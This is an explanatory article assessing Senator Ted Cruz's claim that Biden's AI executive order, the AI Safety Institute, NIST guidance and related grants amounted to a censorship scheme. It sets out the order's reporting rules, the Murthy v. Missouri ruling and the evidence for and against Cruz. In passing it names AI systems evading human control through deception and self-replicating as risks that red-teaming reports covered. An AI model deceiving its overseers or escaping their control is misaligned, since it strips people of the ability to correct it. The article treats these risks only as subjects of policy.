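# Ted Cruz's charge that Biden-era AI safety policy was a censorship scheme

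## Biden's AI order, the AI Safety Institute and the dispute over online speech

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, argued in 2024 and 2025 that the Biden administration's work on AI safety was a way of controlling speech. He criticized President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, a new AI Safety Institute inside a federal standards agency, federal research grants, and the outside groups that advised on the policy, including the RAND Corporation, a think tank. In a September 2024 letter to RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz linked the order to what he called the administration's "censorship agenda" on social media.

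Cruz wrote that letter as ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, on the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. He held that post in 2023 and 2024, when Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, chaired the committee. He became chairman in January 2025, after Republicans won the Senate. Because the committee has jurisdiction over science and technology research, it oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research.

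### The AI Executive Order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the AI Executive Order, on October 30, 2023. Lawfare lists the softer measures that preceded it: a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an optional guide for organizations. The order was much broader. Representative Gerald Connolly, a Democrat who supported it, said it covered more than 50 agencies and more than 100 actions at a March 2024 hearing, published as the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024).

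Its main demands on AI developers are in Section 4 of the text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). They concern "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical settings a model learns in training) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A company developing such a model, or intending to, had to give the government information on:

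- its training plans, and how it protected the training process from attack;
- who held the model's weights (the learned parameters themselves) and how they guarded them;
- how the model performed in red-teaming, meaning tests that deliberately try to make a system fail or produce harmful output, and what the company had done in response.

Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The reporting provisions did not require a company to get a license, pass a test or change a model's answers before release. But they gave NIST's planned red-teaming guidance more force than voluntary guidance usually has, because companies would have to report the results of tests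 based on it.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for legal authority, a 1950s law meant to secure critical supplies in wartime or a national emergency. Republicans objected. Nancy Mace of South Carolina, who chaired the March 2024 hearing, called it "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal", and cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general who said that the Act lets the government promote production, not regulate a new technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made much the same argument at the hearing. Mace's opening statement dealt with statutory power, trade secrets and competition with China. She did not mention censorship, so Cruz's complaint differed from the most prominent objection at that hearing.

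NIST's role under the order was to write guidance. It had 270 days to produce the Generative AI Profile, a companion to its Risk Management Framework that covers AI that generates text, images and other content. NIST also had to produce red-teaming guidelines and start work on benchmarks for auditing AI capabilities that could cause harm, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the named examples. Following the guidance was voluntary, but defenders of the order tend to leave out a qualification about critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security had to build the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and White House officials then had to coordinate steps toward making all or part of those guidelines mandatory.

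Other agencies had tasks that dealt directly with weapons. The Energy Department had to develop tools to test whether models could generate nuclear, chemical or biological threats, and the White House science office had to set up a screening framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA.

Section 4 also covers synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio and video that algorithms have generated or significantly altered. Commerce had to report on methods for labeling, detecting and tracing such material, and for preventing AI from producing child sexual abuse images or intimate images of real people without their consent. Guidance would follow the report. The synthetic-content provisions called for federal agencies to label and authenticate their own material, but did not require private companies to label theirs.

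Section 7 of the order covers bias and equity. It is mostly about decisions that automated systems make or inform, such as who gets parole, a public benefit, a job interview, an apartment or a mortgage. Section 10, on the government's own use of AI, required the White House budget office to recommend safeguards against, among other things, discriminatory or misleading output from generative AI.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, according to the US Code note reproduced by CustomsMobile. In another order, printed in the Federal Register (2025) on January 31, he directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

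### The AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, and placed it inside NIST. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the Institute would help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and would focus on evaluating the most advanced models. Congress had passed no law creating the Institute, though a bipartisan bill led by Cantwell would have done so. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, she described the Institute's products as "voluntary guidelines and tests".

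The Institute had no power to regulate. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had helped drive the AI Executive Order from the White House National Economic Council. In a July 2024 interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), she said that the Institute was not a regulator and that its work was to test new models before release, write guidance, and do research. All the leading developers had committed to work with the Institute on tests. Kelly thought they had good reason to, since a serious accident would put people off using AI at all.

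Cruz did not believe the cooperation was truly voluntary. In a statement for an October 2025 hearing, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Shut Your App* (2026), he wrote that the administration had "volun-told" developers to let NIST test their products. The suspicion has some basis, since a company may find it hard to refuse a request from a government that could later regulate it. But it needs evidence of pressure, especially because the Institute itself could not fine a developer or block a release.

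The Institute had a consortium of outside members. On November 2, 2023, NIST (2023) invited applications from any organization interested in AI safety that could contribute expertise, data, models, computing infrastructure or space for visiting researchers. Members would sign a cooperative research agreement. NIST wanted expertise ranging from AI metrology (the science of measuring what AI systems do) to "responsible AI" and "socio-technical methodologies", which study technology together with its social setting. When the consortium launched on February 8, 2024, it had more than 200 members from industry, academia, labor and civil society, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). By July Kelly put the number at 280, including the companies building the most advanced models, and the Institute had just set up task forces on subjects such as biosecurity and the use of the Generative AI Profile.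 Members helped NIST improve its tests and guidance, but they too had no authority over other companies.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

### Two meanings of "AI safety"

Much of the dispute arises because people use "AI safety" to mean two different things. One is preventing damage from dangerous capabilities, such as AI helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping human control. The other is preventing harmful content and unfair treatment, such as hateful text, misinformation or biased decisions.

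The difference matters a great deal for free speech. Checking whether a model can help design a pathogen requires little political judgment, but testing its answers for misinformation requires someone to decide what is true. If a government agency writes that test, a company may train its model to give the answers officials prefer. Bias falls in between. Rejecting mortgage applicants because of their race is unlawful, and stopping a system from doing it censors nobody, but a chatbot's remarks about race are much closer to speech.

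Federal policy did combine these concerns, at least on paper. The AI Executive Order opens by listing disinformation and bias alongside national security risks, and its definition of red-teaming covers discriminatory output as well as misuse. *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a summary of the Institute's planned work by the law firm Akin Gump, lists "mitigating algorithmic discrimination" along with safety testing and content authentication. Cruz therefore had some evidence for his complaint that "safety" had become a broad word in Washington.

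There is also a fair amount of evidence against Cruz's charge. The definition of a dual-use foundation model, which determined who had to report, contains nothing about bias or misinformation. Kelly distinguished the underlying frontier models, which were the Institute's responsibility, from uses of AI in lending or hiring, which she left to existing regulators. The distinction was not entirely clear, because when she explained the Institute's draft guidance on deliberate misuse, she named synthetic content depicting events that never happened along with cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A fake video can be fraud or political satire, and the word "misuse" alone does not determine which it is.

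### Jawboning, CISA and *Murthy v. Missouri*

Cruz distrusted the word "safety" because of an earlier fight over social media. He wrote in his October 2025 statement that officials had pressed technology companies to suppress posts "under the guise of 'safety' or 'national security.'" Informal government pressure on private companies to restrict lawful speech is usually called jawboning.

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so a platform such as Facebook may take down a lawful post that breaks its rules. An official may publicly say the post is wrong, but using threats to get it removed raises a constitutional problem. Cantwell said at the same hearing that persuading companies to enforce their own policies differs from threatening them with retaliation. Most arguments about jawboning are over whether officials persuaded or threatened a company in a given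 case.

Federal officials had a lot of contact with social media platforms during the pandemic. According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), White House officials urged platforms, in public and in private, to do more about vaccine misinformation, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) flagged example posts. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) talked to platforms about false election claims before the 2020 and 2022 elections. CISA is a Homeland Security agency that mainly protects computer networks and other infrastructure, including election systems. Its election work included "switchboarding", in which it received reports of false claims about voting from others, such as local election officials, and forwarded them to the platforms. The contacts before the 2020 election took place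 under Trump, which makes it hard to describe all of this as a Biden program.

Missouri and Louisiana sued in 2022, and five social media users joined them as plaintiffs. A federal district court in Louisiana ordered the government to stop many of these communications. The Fifth Circuit appeals court narrowed that order but agreed that officials had probably gone too far by coercing or "significantly encouraging" the platforms. According to *Supreme Court Sees Through The Nonsense, Rejects Lower Courts' Rulings*, a post on the technology blog Techdirt that harshly criticized the lower courts, the appeals judges first found that CISA had not coerced anyone, then reissued their opinion a few weeks later saying that it had, without explaining the change.

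On June 26, 2024, the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. "We begin—and end—with standing", Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority, as quoted by the National Constitution Center. To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. These plaintiffs wanted an order about future conduct, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of them because of a particular government defendant's actions. The majority found that they had not shown this, since the platforms had begun restricting their COVID posts before the government contacts at issue, had their own reasons to moderate, and often used their own judgment. The most intense communications had also died down by the time the health activist Jill Hines, the plaintiff with the best evidence, filed suit.

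The majority also said that the government had played a role in at least some of the platforms' decisions, but it did not decide whether that role was unconstitutional. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, would have gone further, and wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy Dissent* (2024) that "valuable speech was also suppressed". The phrase "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign", which Cruz put in the first sentence of his letter to RAND, comes from that dissent and is not a finding of the Court.

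Politicians on both sides have wrongly treated the ruling as a decision on the merits. Fortune (2024) reported that on the day of the ruling, the White House press secretary said it would help the administration continue its "important work" with technology companies, while Louisiana's attorney general, Liz Murrill, said it gave the government "a free pass" to threaten them. At the 2025 hearing, Cantwell said the Court had "rejected allegations" of censorship. Senator Eric Schmitt, who had filed the suit as Missouri's attorney general, correctly replied that the Court had ruled only on standing, although the phrases Cantwell quoted about the platforms' independent judgment do reflect the majority's reasoning.

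The lawsuit then returned to the district court. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order against federal censorship, which left the states suing a government that largely agreed with them. The two sides settled in March 2026. The Missouri Attorney General's Office's *Consent Decree* (2026) presents the agreement as an alternative to further litigation. It prohibits the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening social media companies with punishment unless they remove or suppress protected speech, according to the wording quoted in the Louisiana Attorney General's Office's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* Those agencies also may not direct or veto the companies' moderation decisions.

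Officials may still give platforms information and call posts false, provided they attach no threat, as the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree* (2026) explains. The decree covers only the plaintiffs and five platforms and lasts ten years, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). The Brownstone Institute, a fierce critic of pandemic policy, dismissed its concessions as "decorative". The decree does not bind NIST or NSF, the agencies at the center of Cruz's argument about AI.

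In May 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) also settled a related case while it was before a federal appeals court. Alex Berenson, a journalist whom Twitter had banned over his posts about COVID vaccines, had sued Biden and others.

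## What Cruz charged and the evidence he offered

Cruz built his case in letters, speeches and a committee report from July 2024 to October 2025. His September 2024 letter to RAND comes closest to setting out the whole case, and the later documents strengthen parts of it.

### The argument

Cruz's argument begins with the pressure on social media platforms over "safety" and "misinformation", and he had real evidence of it. In August 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the Biden administration had pressured the company to censor COVID posts. Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee staff cited the statement in *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, their September 2025 report on CISA.

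The administration then gave similar reasons for its AI policy. Vice President Kamala Harris, whom Cruz called the "AI Czar", told reporters at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 that "one of the greatest threats to democracy is mis- and disinformation". She said AI made it harder to tell what was fact.

Cruz also pointed to the organizations involved, including RAND, which had researched misinformation, disinformation and malinformation for Homeland Security and then helped write the AI Executive Order. He wrote that the people shaping AI rules were "the very same ones" who had helped censor social media.

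Finally, Cruz argued that the government could have watched and controlled social media far more easily if it had regulated the industry in its infancy, and that AI was still at that stage. If NIST wrote the safety standards and companies had to report how their models performed, he argued, officials could "determine, at the technology's outset, what content Americans can see and share".

Cruz could have made more of the fact that government pressure is harder to detect in an AI model than on social media. When an official gets a post taken down, its author usually finds out and can complain or sue. If a developer trains a model to avoid an answer because a federal test penalizes that answer, no post is deleted, and perhaps nobody knows that anything is missing. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* could not establish standing, and a chatbot user would find it even harder to do so.

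The weakest step in Cruz's argument is inferring a similar purpose from similar words. An official who worries about misinformation may want to delete it, but may also want to study, label or rebut it. Cruz therefore needed evidence that the AI work would let officials choose what models say. His documents contain less of that evidence than their language suggests, and the earliest are mainly about other subjects.

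### Company money and regulatory capture

On July 1, 2024, Cruz wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about who was paying for the administration's AI staff (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He sent similar letters to NSF, the Federal Trade Commission and the Transportation Department. The White House had announced in April that agencies had finished everything Biden's AI executive order required within 180 days, though they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs, and Cruz asked who had done the work.

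Cruz suspected that agencies were relying on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities and nonprofits lend employees to the government and keep paying them. Citing press reports, he wrote that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had used the law to fund associates' jobs in the White House science office. He also wrote that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was paying the salaries of fellows at the National Security Council and two departments. He named Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher at the AI Safety Institute, as an official with close ties to a leading company, and wrongly called him the Institute's head.

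Cruz mentioned censorship in one sentence of the five-page letter, where he called "algorithmic discrimination" an alarmist phrase meant to justify the "policing and potential censorship of AI algorithms". His questions were about headcounts, job titles and duties.

Cruz had good reason to ask for more transparency. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had warned in 2022 that the federal personnel office did not know how often agencies used the program, according to Axios' *Scoop*. But Cruz also concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside, and his evidence was mostly about wealthy individuals and the groups they fund. The title of the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, also attributes the funding to the companies.

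None of the four agencies appears to have answered publicly. Almost two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) came closest to providing an answer. The newspaper obtained records on Ben Buchanan, who joined the Biden White House from a Georgetown University research center that Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, funded almost entirely. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan told the newspaper that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff" and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper chiefly linked him to the restriction of chip exports to China, which has nothing to do with speech.

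On July 31, 2024, as the Senate Commerce Committee took up several AI bills, Cruz gave a fuller account of his view. In the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he said that rich AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the danger of their own products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud when lawmakers create a new bureaucracy. He said the rules protect large companies from competition, and called this "regulatory capture", the usual term for an industry gaining control of its own regulation. He mentioned disinformation and bias once, in a mocking list of dangers that also included climate change and the end of the human race.

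Regulatory capture, in which companies use the government to keep out competitors, is a different accusation from the government using companies to censor what people say. The same policy could do both, since a large company might accept rules on speech in return for protection from rivals. But evidence that AI companies wanted regulation does not show that officials wanted to control a chatbot's answers.

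Cruz supported some federal rules about content. In the same speech, he promoted the Take It Down Act, his bill with Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar, which would require platforms to remove fake explicit images of real people when victims notified them. That law would cover a narrow kind of image, but he complained that the harms in the AI Executive Order were "amorphous".

### RAND's part in the order

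Cruz combined the two accusations in his letter of September 13, 2024, to Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive. He called RAND's work on the order "unsurprising" because, he said, RAND had ties to AI companies that would benefit and had already helped the administration censor people online. The committee released the letter three days later, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). The headline attributed a "Censorship Agenda" to Harris, who was the Democratic candidate in the presidential election seven weeks later.

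RAND's influence on the order is the best-documented part of the letter. Matheny said days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had worked especially on Section 4. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that RAND official Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee that September. But Section 4 is largely about weapons, cyberattacks and computing power, so helping to write it does not suggest an interest in controlling speech.

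The letter also covers RAND's funding. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million for work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Cruz called the foundation "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. This is wrong, because most of its money comes from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, as the Washington Examiner reported. It is still fair to ask about conflicts of interest, because Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, and Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND, had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Cruz cited nothing to show that the $16 million paid for work on misinformation.

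Cruz based his claim that RAND had helped with censorship mainly on two Homeland Security contracts. In September 2021, the department hired RAND to help it understand which of its missions were vulnerable to misinformation, disinformation and malinformation (MDM). In June 2022, it gave RAND a contract, without competing bids, to develop a research agenda "to support counter-MDM programming". Cruz also cited a 2023 RAND paper that called for the government to track false information in the metaverse (shared virtual worlds).

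Government-funded research on false information can lead to pressure on platforms, and a senator can reasonably ask whether it did. But Cruz identified no post that a platform removed because of RAND's work. He wrote only that watchdog groups had "raised concerns" about awards like these, and he noted in a footnote that the administration froze millions of dollars in MDM research contracts in the summer of 2022.

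The most relevant item in the letter is an April 2024 RAND paper by Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra on the threat that generative AI poses to reliable information. It suggested that the federal government consider requiring "basic content moderation regimes" at AI companies, for instance through rules about training data or filters on a model's inputs and outputs. It also suggested making developers liable for their content. Rules like these could give the government a great deal of influence over a model's answers, so Cruz was right that people in Washington had proposed this. But RAND published the paper almost six months after Biden signed the order, as advice on what the government might do next, so it is poor evidence of what RAND had put into the order.

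Cruz asked RAND to explain its role, name the staff involved, and list its federal grants and contracts on misinformation or AI, all by September 27. RAND does not appear to have replied publicly. The closest thing to an answer is the spokesperson's earlier remark about initial recommendations.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI

After Trump won the election, Cruz turned to foreign influence. On November 21, 2024, he wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland to ask whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, had registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The law generally requires people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a "foreign principal", such as a foreign government, to register and disclose what they do. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) made the letter public on December 2.

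Cruz showed that the Centre was active in American policy. It had sent comments to federal agencies, spoken at a Senate forum on AI and lobbied in Washington. That week it was holding a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute. The Centre also belonged to the American AI Safety Institute's consortium, and NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of AI models cited it several times.

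Under the passages Cruz quoted, a foreign agent acts at a foreign principal's request or under its control, or does work that the principal directs or largely pays for. Being a foreign organization with opinions about American policy is not enough. Cruz pointed to the conference and to "research collaborations" with the British institute, but offered no evidence of instructions or major funding from the British government. He was also unclear about what he was alleging, since he called the Centre the "principal of a foreign agent" in one place and treated it as the agent in others.

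In his letter, Cruz connected all this to speech through Europe. He wrote that some academics and technocrats define AI's safety risks as "disinformation," "bias and underrepresentation," and "risks to the environment", a list that omits weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. His evidence from NIST's Generative AI Profile was stronger, because its subjects overlap with the concerns he said CISA had used to justify censorship. The Commerce Department had announced that the profile would help developers deal with "mis- and disinformation or hate speech and other harmful content".

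Cruz also warned that if the left imported the European Union's AI policies, it would import the EU's "censorship capabilities" too. As signs that this was happening, he cited an April 2024 agreement between the United States and Britain on evaluating AI models and an international AI treaty from that September. He quoted nothing about speech from either, and complained that Congress had not received the agreement with Britain.

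The Centre told FedScoop that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate fully with the authorities if required (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*). Reuters carried the same statement (Coulter, 2024, *Senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence on AI policy*). NIST and the Justice Department did not immediately comment to FedScoop, and the Justice Department does not appear to have answered publicly since.

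### The Future of Privacy Forum's grants

In April 2025 Cruz, now chairman, wrote to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington nonprofit, about two grants it had received from NSF and the Energy Department in February 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). The grants paid for a network of experts on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let researchers analyze sensitive data while protecting the people it describes. NSF announced at the time that the project fulfilled a mandate in the AI Executive Order and would prioritize uses that helped agencies "ensure the equitable use of AI".

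FPF had also joined the Institute's consortium. Cruz wrote that the real aim of that effort was to let the administration build a framework "that could be used for policing speech considered objectionable by left-wing arbiters".

Cruz's reasons, given in a footnote, concern the Generative AI Profile, not the grants. NIST had listed "offensive or hateful language" and "stereotypical content" among the risks of generative AI. It also cited a study of "representational harms". Cruz's example of such a harm was software that tags a photo of marching suffragettes without mentioning the injustices women faced. He then described two ways voluntary guidance could gain legal force. Under Biden, White House purchasing rules had made NIST's framework binding on federal agencies, and state AI bills in Virginia, Texas and Colorado had drawn on it.

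This argument is better than most in the letter, because lawmakers do sometimes turn voluntary standards into requirements. But the state bills were mostly about discrimination. They generally required developers to share information about their systems and required companies using those systems to assess the risk of bias, according to a news story excerpted in the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*.

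Cruz also accused the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) of hiding its past, and he was right that it had changed its website. An old listing on the site confirms that FPF's original announcement said the grants would "Advance White House Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence". The page is now titled *FPF Awarded DOE and NSF Grants to Advance Privacy Enhancing Technologies*. It quotes an NSF official on helping people "benefit from" data, while NSF's version of the sentence reads "benefit equitably".

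FPF had an obvious motive for the change, since Trump had just revoked Biden's order and told agencies to end "equity-related" grants. Cruz called the change "Orwellian", and it does not reflect well on FPF, though the page still gives both grant numbers. But a nonprofit's attempt to keep its funding under a new president is not evidence that the money had paid for policing speech.

The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, went further than Cruz's letter. It described FPF as a "woke AI nonprofit" that had used federal grant money to push states to adopt left-wing AI laws. In the letter, Cruz only wondered to what extent the grants had influenced FPF's work with the states.

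FPF does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, had already faced similar criticism over a working group of state lawmakers that FPF supported. In January 2025 he called FPF a "neutral facilitator." A month later, in *FPF Clarifies Non-Partisan State Work* (2025), he ended FPF's involvement in the group, citing a wish to be seen as politically neutral. The group's steering committee included Republicans from Alaska, Florida and Texas. The Texas member, Giovanni Capriglione, had introduced the state bill that Cruz's press release attacked.

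### The CISA report's pages on AI

Cruz's committee published its report on CISA on September 29, 2025. Most of it covers social media and elections, with about four pages on AI near the end. The committee linked these subjects to AI using two memos by Jonathan Meyer, Homeland Security's general counsel under Biden, about setting up a group of department lawyers to coordinate advice on new technology.

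The memos show that the department was careless with its overseers, or worse. It gave the inspector general the first memo, from May 2023, as proof that it had acted on a recommendation about disinformation, and the inspector general closed the matter. But the group had never met, and Meyer did not establish it until May 2024. The committee spent months trying to get the original memo. The report's heading for this part includes the words "Plans to Censor AI", but none of the passages it quotes is about what AI systems may say. They concern legal advice, responsible use of AI within the department, and protection against its misuse.

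The committee conceded that the administration had "stopped short of fully implementing its agenda on AI" at Homeland Security. The committee's main charge was that NIST and NSF had begun to build an apparatus "capable of censoring both AI inputs and outputs".

The committee's argument about NIST started with the Generative AI Profile and its risk categories, such as hateful content, harmful bias and large-scale disinformation. It argued that the Profile "was not merely guidance" because NIST had a testing program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The committee said that ARIA was meant to red-team AI products for offensive content and "speech harms", and that the administration "required" companies that had signed its voluntary AI pledge to take part. Whether participation was required matters because a compulsory federal test of a chatbot's speech would be much closer to censorship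 than a document companies could ignore. The footnoted sources include an announcement of signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and a White House fact sheet with "voluntary commitment" in its title.

The committee also objected, correctly, that the order's definition of red-teaming was much broader than the term's traditional meaning in computer security, the search for weaknesses that hackers could exploit. The committee wrote that the definition also covered misinformation, but the wording it quoted refers to "harmful or discriminatory outputs" and does not mention misinformation, so that claim depends on how an official would read "harmful".

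NSF was involved through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a program to give researchers and students access to computing power and data. Congress had ordered a task force to study the idea. In January 2023 the task force recommended that NAIRR protect civil rights, promote diversity and set a standard for "responsible AI research". The committee wrote that the recommendations made clear how the government would use NAIRR to monitor speech. The passages it quoted are about diversity, bias and research ethics, and none mentions monitoring speech.

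It cited one project as proof that NAIRR was favoring political research. The project, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how well language models can measure things like income inequality and the representation of race in stories. Studying how race appears in stories does not stop anybody from writing them, though a reader may still think the project a poor use of public computing time.

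Much of the committee's conclusion is about what might have happened next. The committee wrote that it was "likely a matter of time" before the administration pushed for limits on what AI models say, and "plausible" that Homeland Security would have monitored their output. Such predictions can be reasonable, given what officials had done with social media, but they are not findings that officials had censored AI.

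CISA officials deny that the agency censored anyone even on social media. They say they helped states notify platforms about election misinformation and never instructed or coerced companies to act on it, according to MeriTalk. Meta and Google gave similar accounts in letters that the committee printed at the back of its report. Meta wrote that "our content moderation decisions are our own", and Google wrote that it does not "partner" with CISA on moderation. NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, told Congress in 2023 that "NSF does not engage in censorship". Cruz quoted and rejected that denial in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Demands Answers on Taxpayer-Funded Censorship*. The officials and companies all had an interest in denying censorship, and the companies' letters are about CISA, not the White House pressure that Zuckerberg described.

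The committee recommended that Congress, before considering any new federal AI regulation, pass "guardrails" to prevent CAISI (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and NAIRR from "curtailing speech in the name of addressing so-called harms". It also wanted agencies to disclose their contacts with companies about speech, and platforms to have a way to report government pressure. It did not call for closing CAISI.

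Cruz was less cautious at a hearing the following week. In his statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz* (2025), he described the apparatus that the administration had only begun to build as already working. He said that through its control of AI, it "was deciding what information Americans could see and consume".

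## What the order, the guidance, the tests and the grants show

Defenders of the AI Safety Institute answer that companies chose whether to work with it, and that its staff studied whether AI models could help people hack computers or misuse biology. In more than a year of accusations, Cruz does not appear to have named a post, article or chatbot answer that the Institute got anyone to take down.

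This is a strong defense of the Institute, but a weaker one of NIST as a whole. Other NIST staff wrote about hateful language, stereotypes and misinformation, and some wording in Biden's order was loose enough to cover speech.

### The order

A footnote at the start of Cruz's letter to RAND credits a quotation from the *Murthy* dissent to Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the dissent but did not write it. That error is minor. His claim that officials would "determine" what Americans can see depends on his description of Section 4 of the order, so the table compares the letter, as the Senate Commerce Committee published it, with the order's text in the Federal Register.

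| | Cruz's letter | Section 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to report | "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model" | Companies developing, or intending to develop, a potential dual-use foundation model; initially, one above the order's computing threshold |
| What they had to report | "records of all AI training, development, and production", plus "safety evaluation" reports | Training activities and security, control of the model's weights, red-teaming results and any fixes |
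| What the tests would measure | Conformity with "woke AI 'safety' standards" | Whatever NIST put in its red-teaming guidance |
| What officials could do | "determine" what content Americans can see and share | Read the reports; the reporting rules gave them no power to block a release or change an answer |

Cruz was roughly right that companies had to report a good deal to the government, but he was wrong about which companies. The requirement applied only to those above the threshold. His next sentence mentions dual-use foundation models, but he never explained how narrow that term is, and a small company training an ordinary chatbot had nothing to report. The closest match in Section 4 to his quoted phrase "safety evaluation" is in a passage on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. He took his broad definition of "AI risks" from a remark by Kamala Harris, not from the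 order.

The evidence on the tests supports him more. As his committee later pointed out, the order's definition of red-teaming covered "harmful or discriminatory outputs". The order also directed NIST to write red-teaming guidance for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems, and NIST's criteria for trustworthy AI include fairness, "with harmful bias managed". NIST could have relied on that wording to write a test for prejudiced answers, and the largest developers would then have had to send the government their results.

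In his letter, Cruz overlooked the phrase in the reporting rules that comes closest to political speech, which might have helped him more. Until NIST finished its guidance, developers had to report any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replicating AI, and "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events". The last item could mean an AI system sabotaging a power station, but it could also mean one writing messages to sway voters, which is often legal. However, the rule covered only tests that a company had already chosen to run, and it did not say what the results should be.

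### The guidance

The order required companies to report the results of red-teaming based on guidance NIST wrote under Section 4.1(a)(ii). NIST wrote the Generative AI Profile, the source of most of Cruz's examples, under a different clause, Section 4.1(a)(i). On a plain reading, no developer ever had to tell the government how its model performed on the Profile's list of risks.

That list, in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), has twelve entries. Seven have little to do with opinions:

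- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- data privacy;
- environmental impact;
- people relying too much on AI or becoming attached to it;
- information security;
- intellectual property;
- poorly vetted components from suppliers.

The other five concern a model's output. They are confabulation (confidently stated falsehoods), dangerous or hateful content, harmful bias or homogenization, information integrity, and obscene or abusive images.

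The passage on hateful content is Cruz's best evidence. NIST said the risk included "difficulty controlling creation of and public exposure to offensive or hateful language". It called this language "speech" and said it might contribute to violence. American law protects most offensive speech, so a free-speech advocate has good reason to object when a federal agency treats the public's exposure to it as something to control.

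The entry on information integrity covers both honest mistakes and deliberate deception. NIST's main example was a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which spread widely in 2023 and briefly pushed down the stock market. People can recognize that image as false whatever their politics. But NIST also wanted fact to be kept separate from "opinion, and inference", and people disagree bitterly about which claims count as fact on subjects such as vaccines or climate policy.

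Bias raises a similar difficulty. NIST noted that when image generators were asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges, they showed too few women, racial minorities and people with disabilities. It did not say whether pictures of judges should match the real judiciary or the whole population, and it conceded in a footnote that people can disagree about when a difference between groups counts as a harm.

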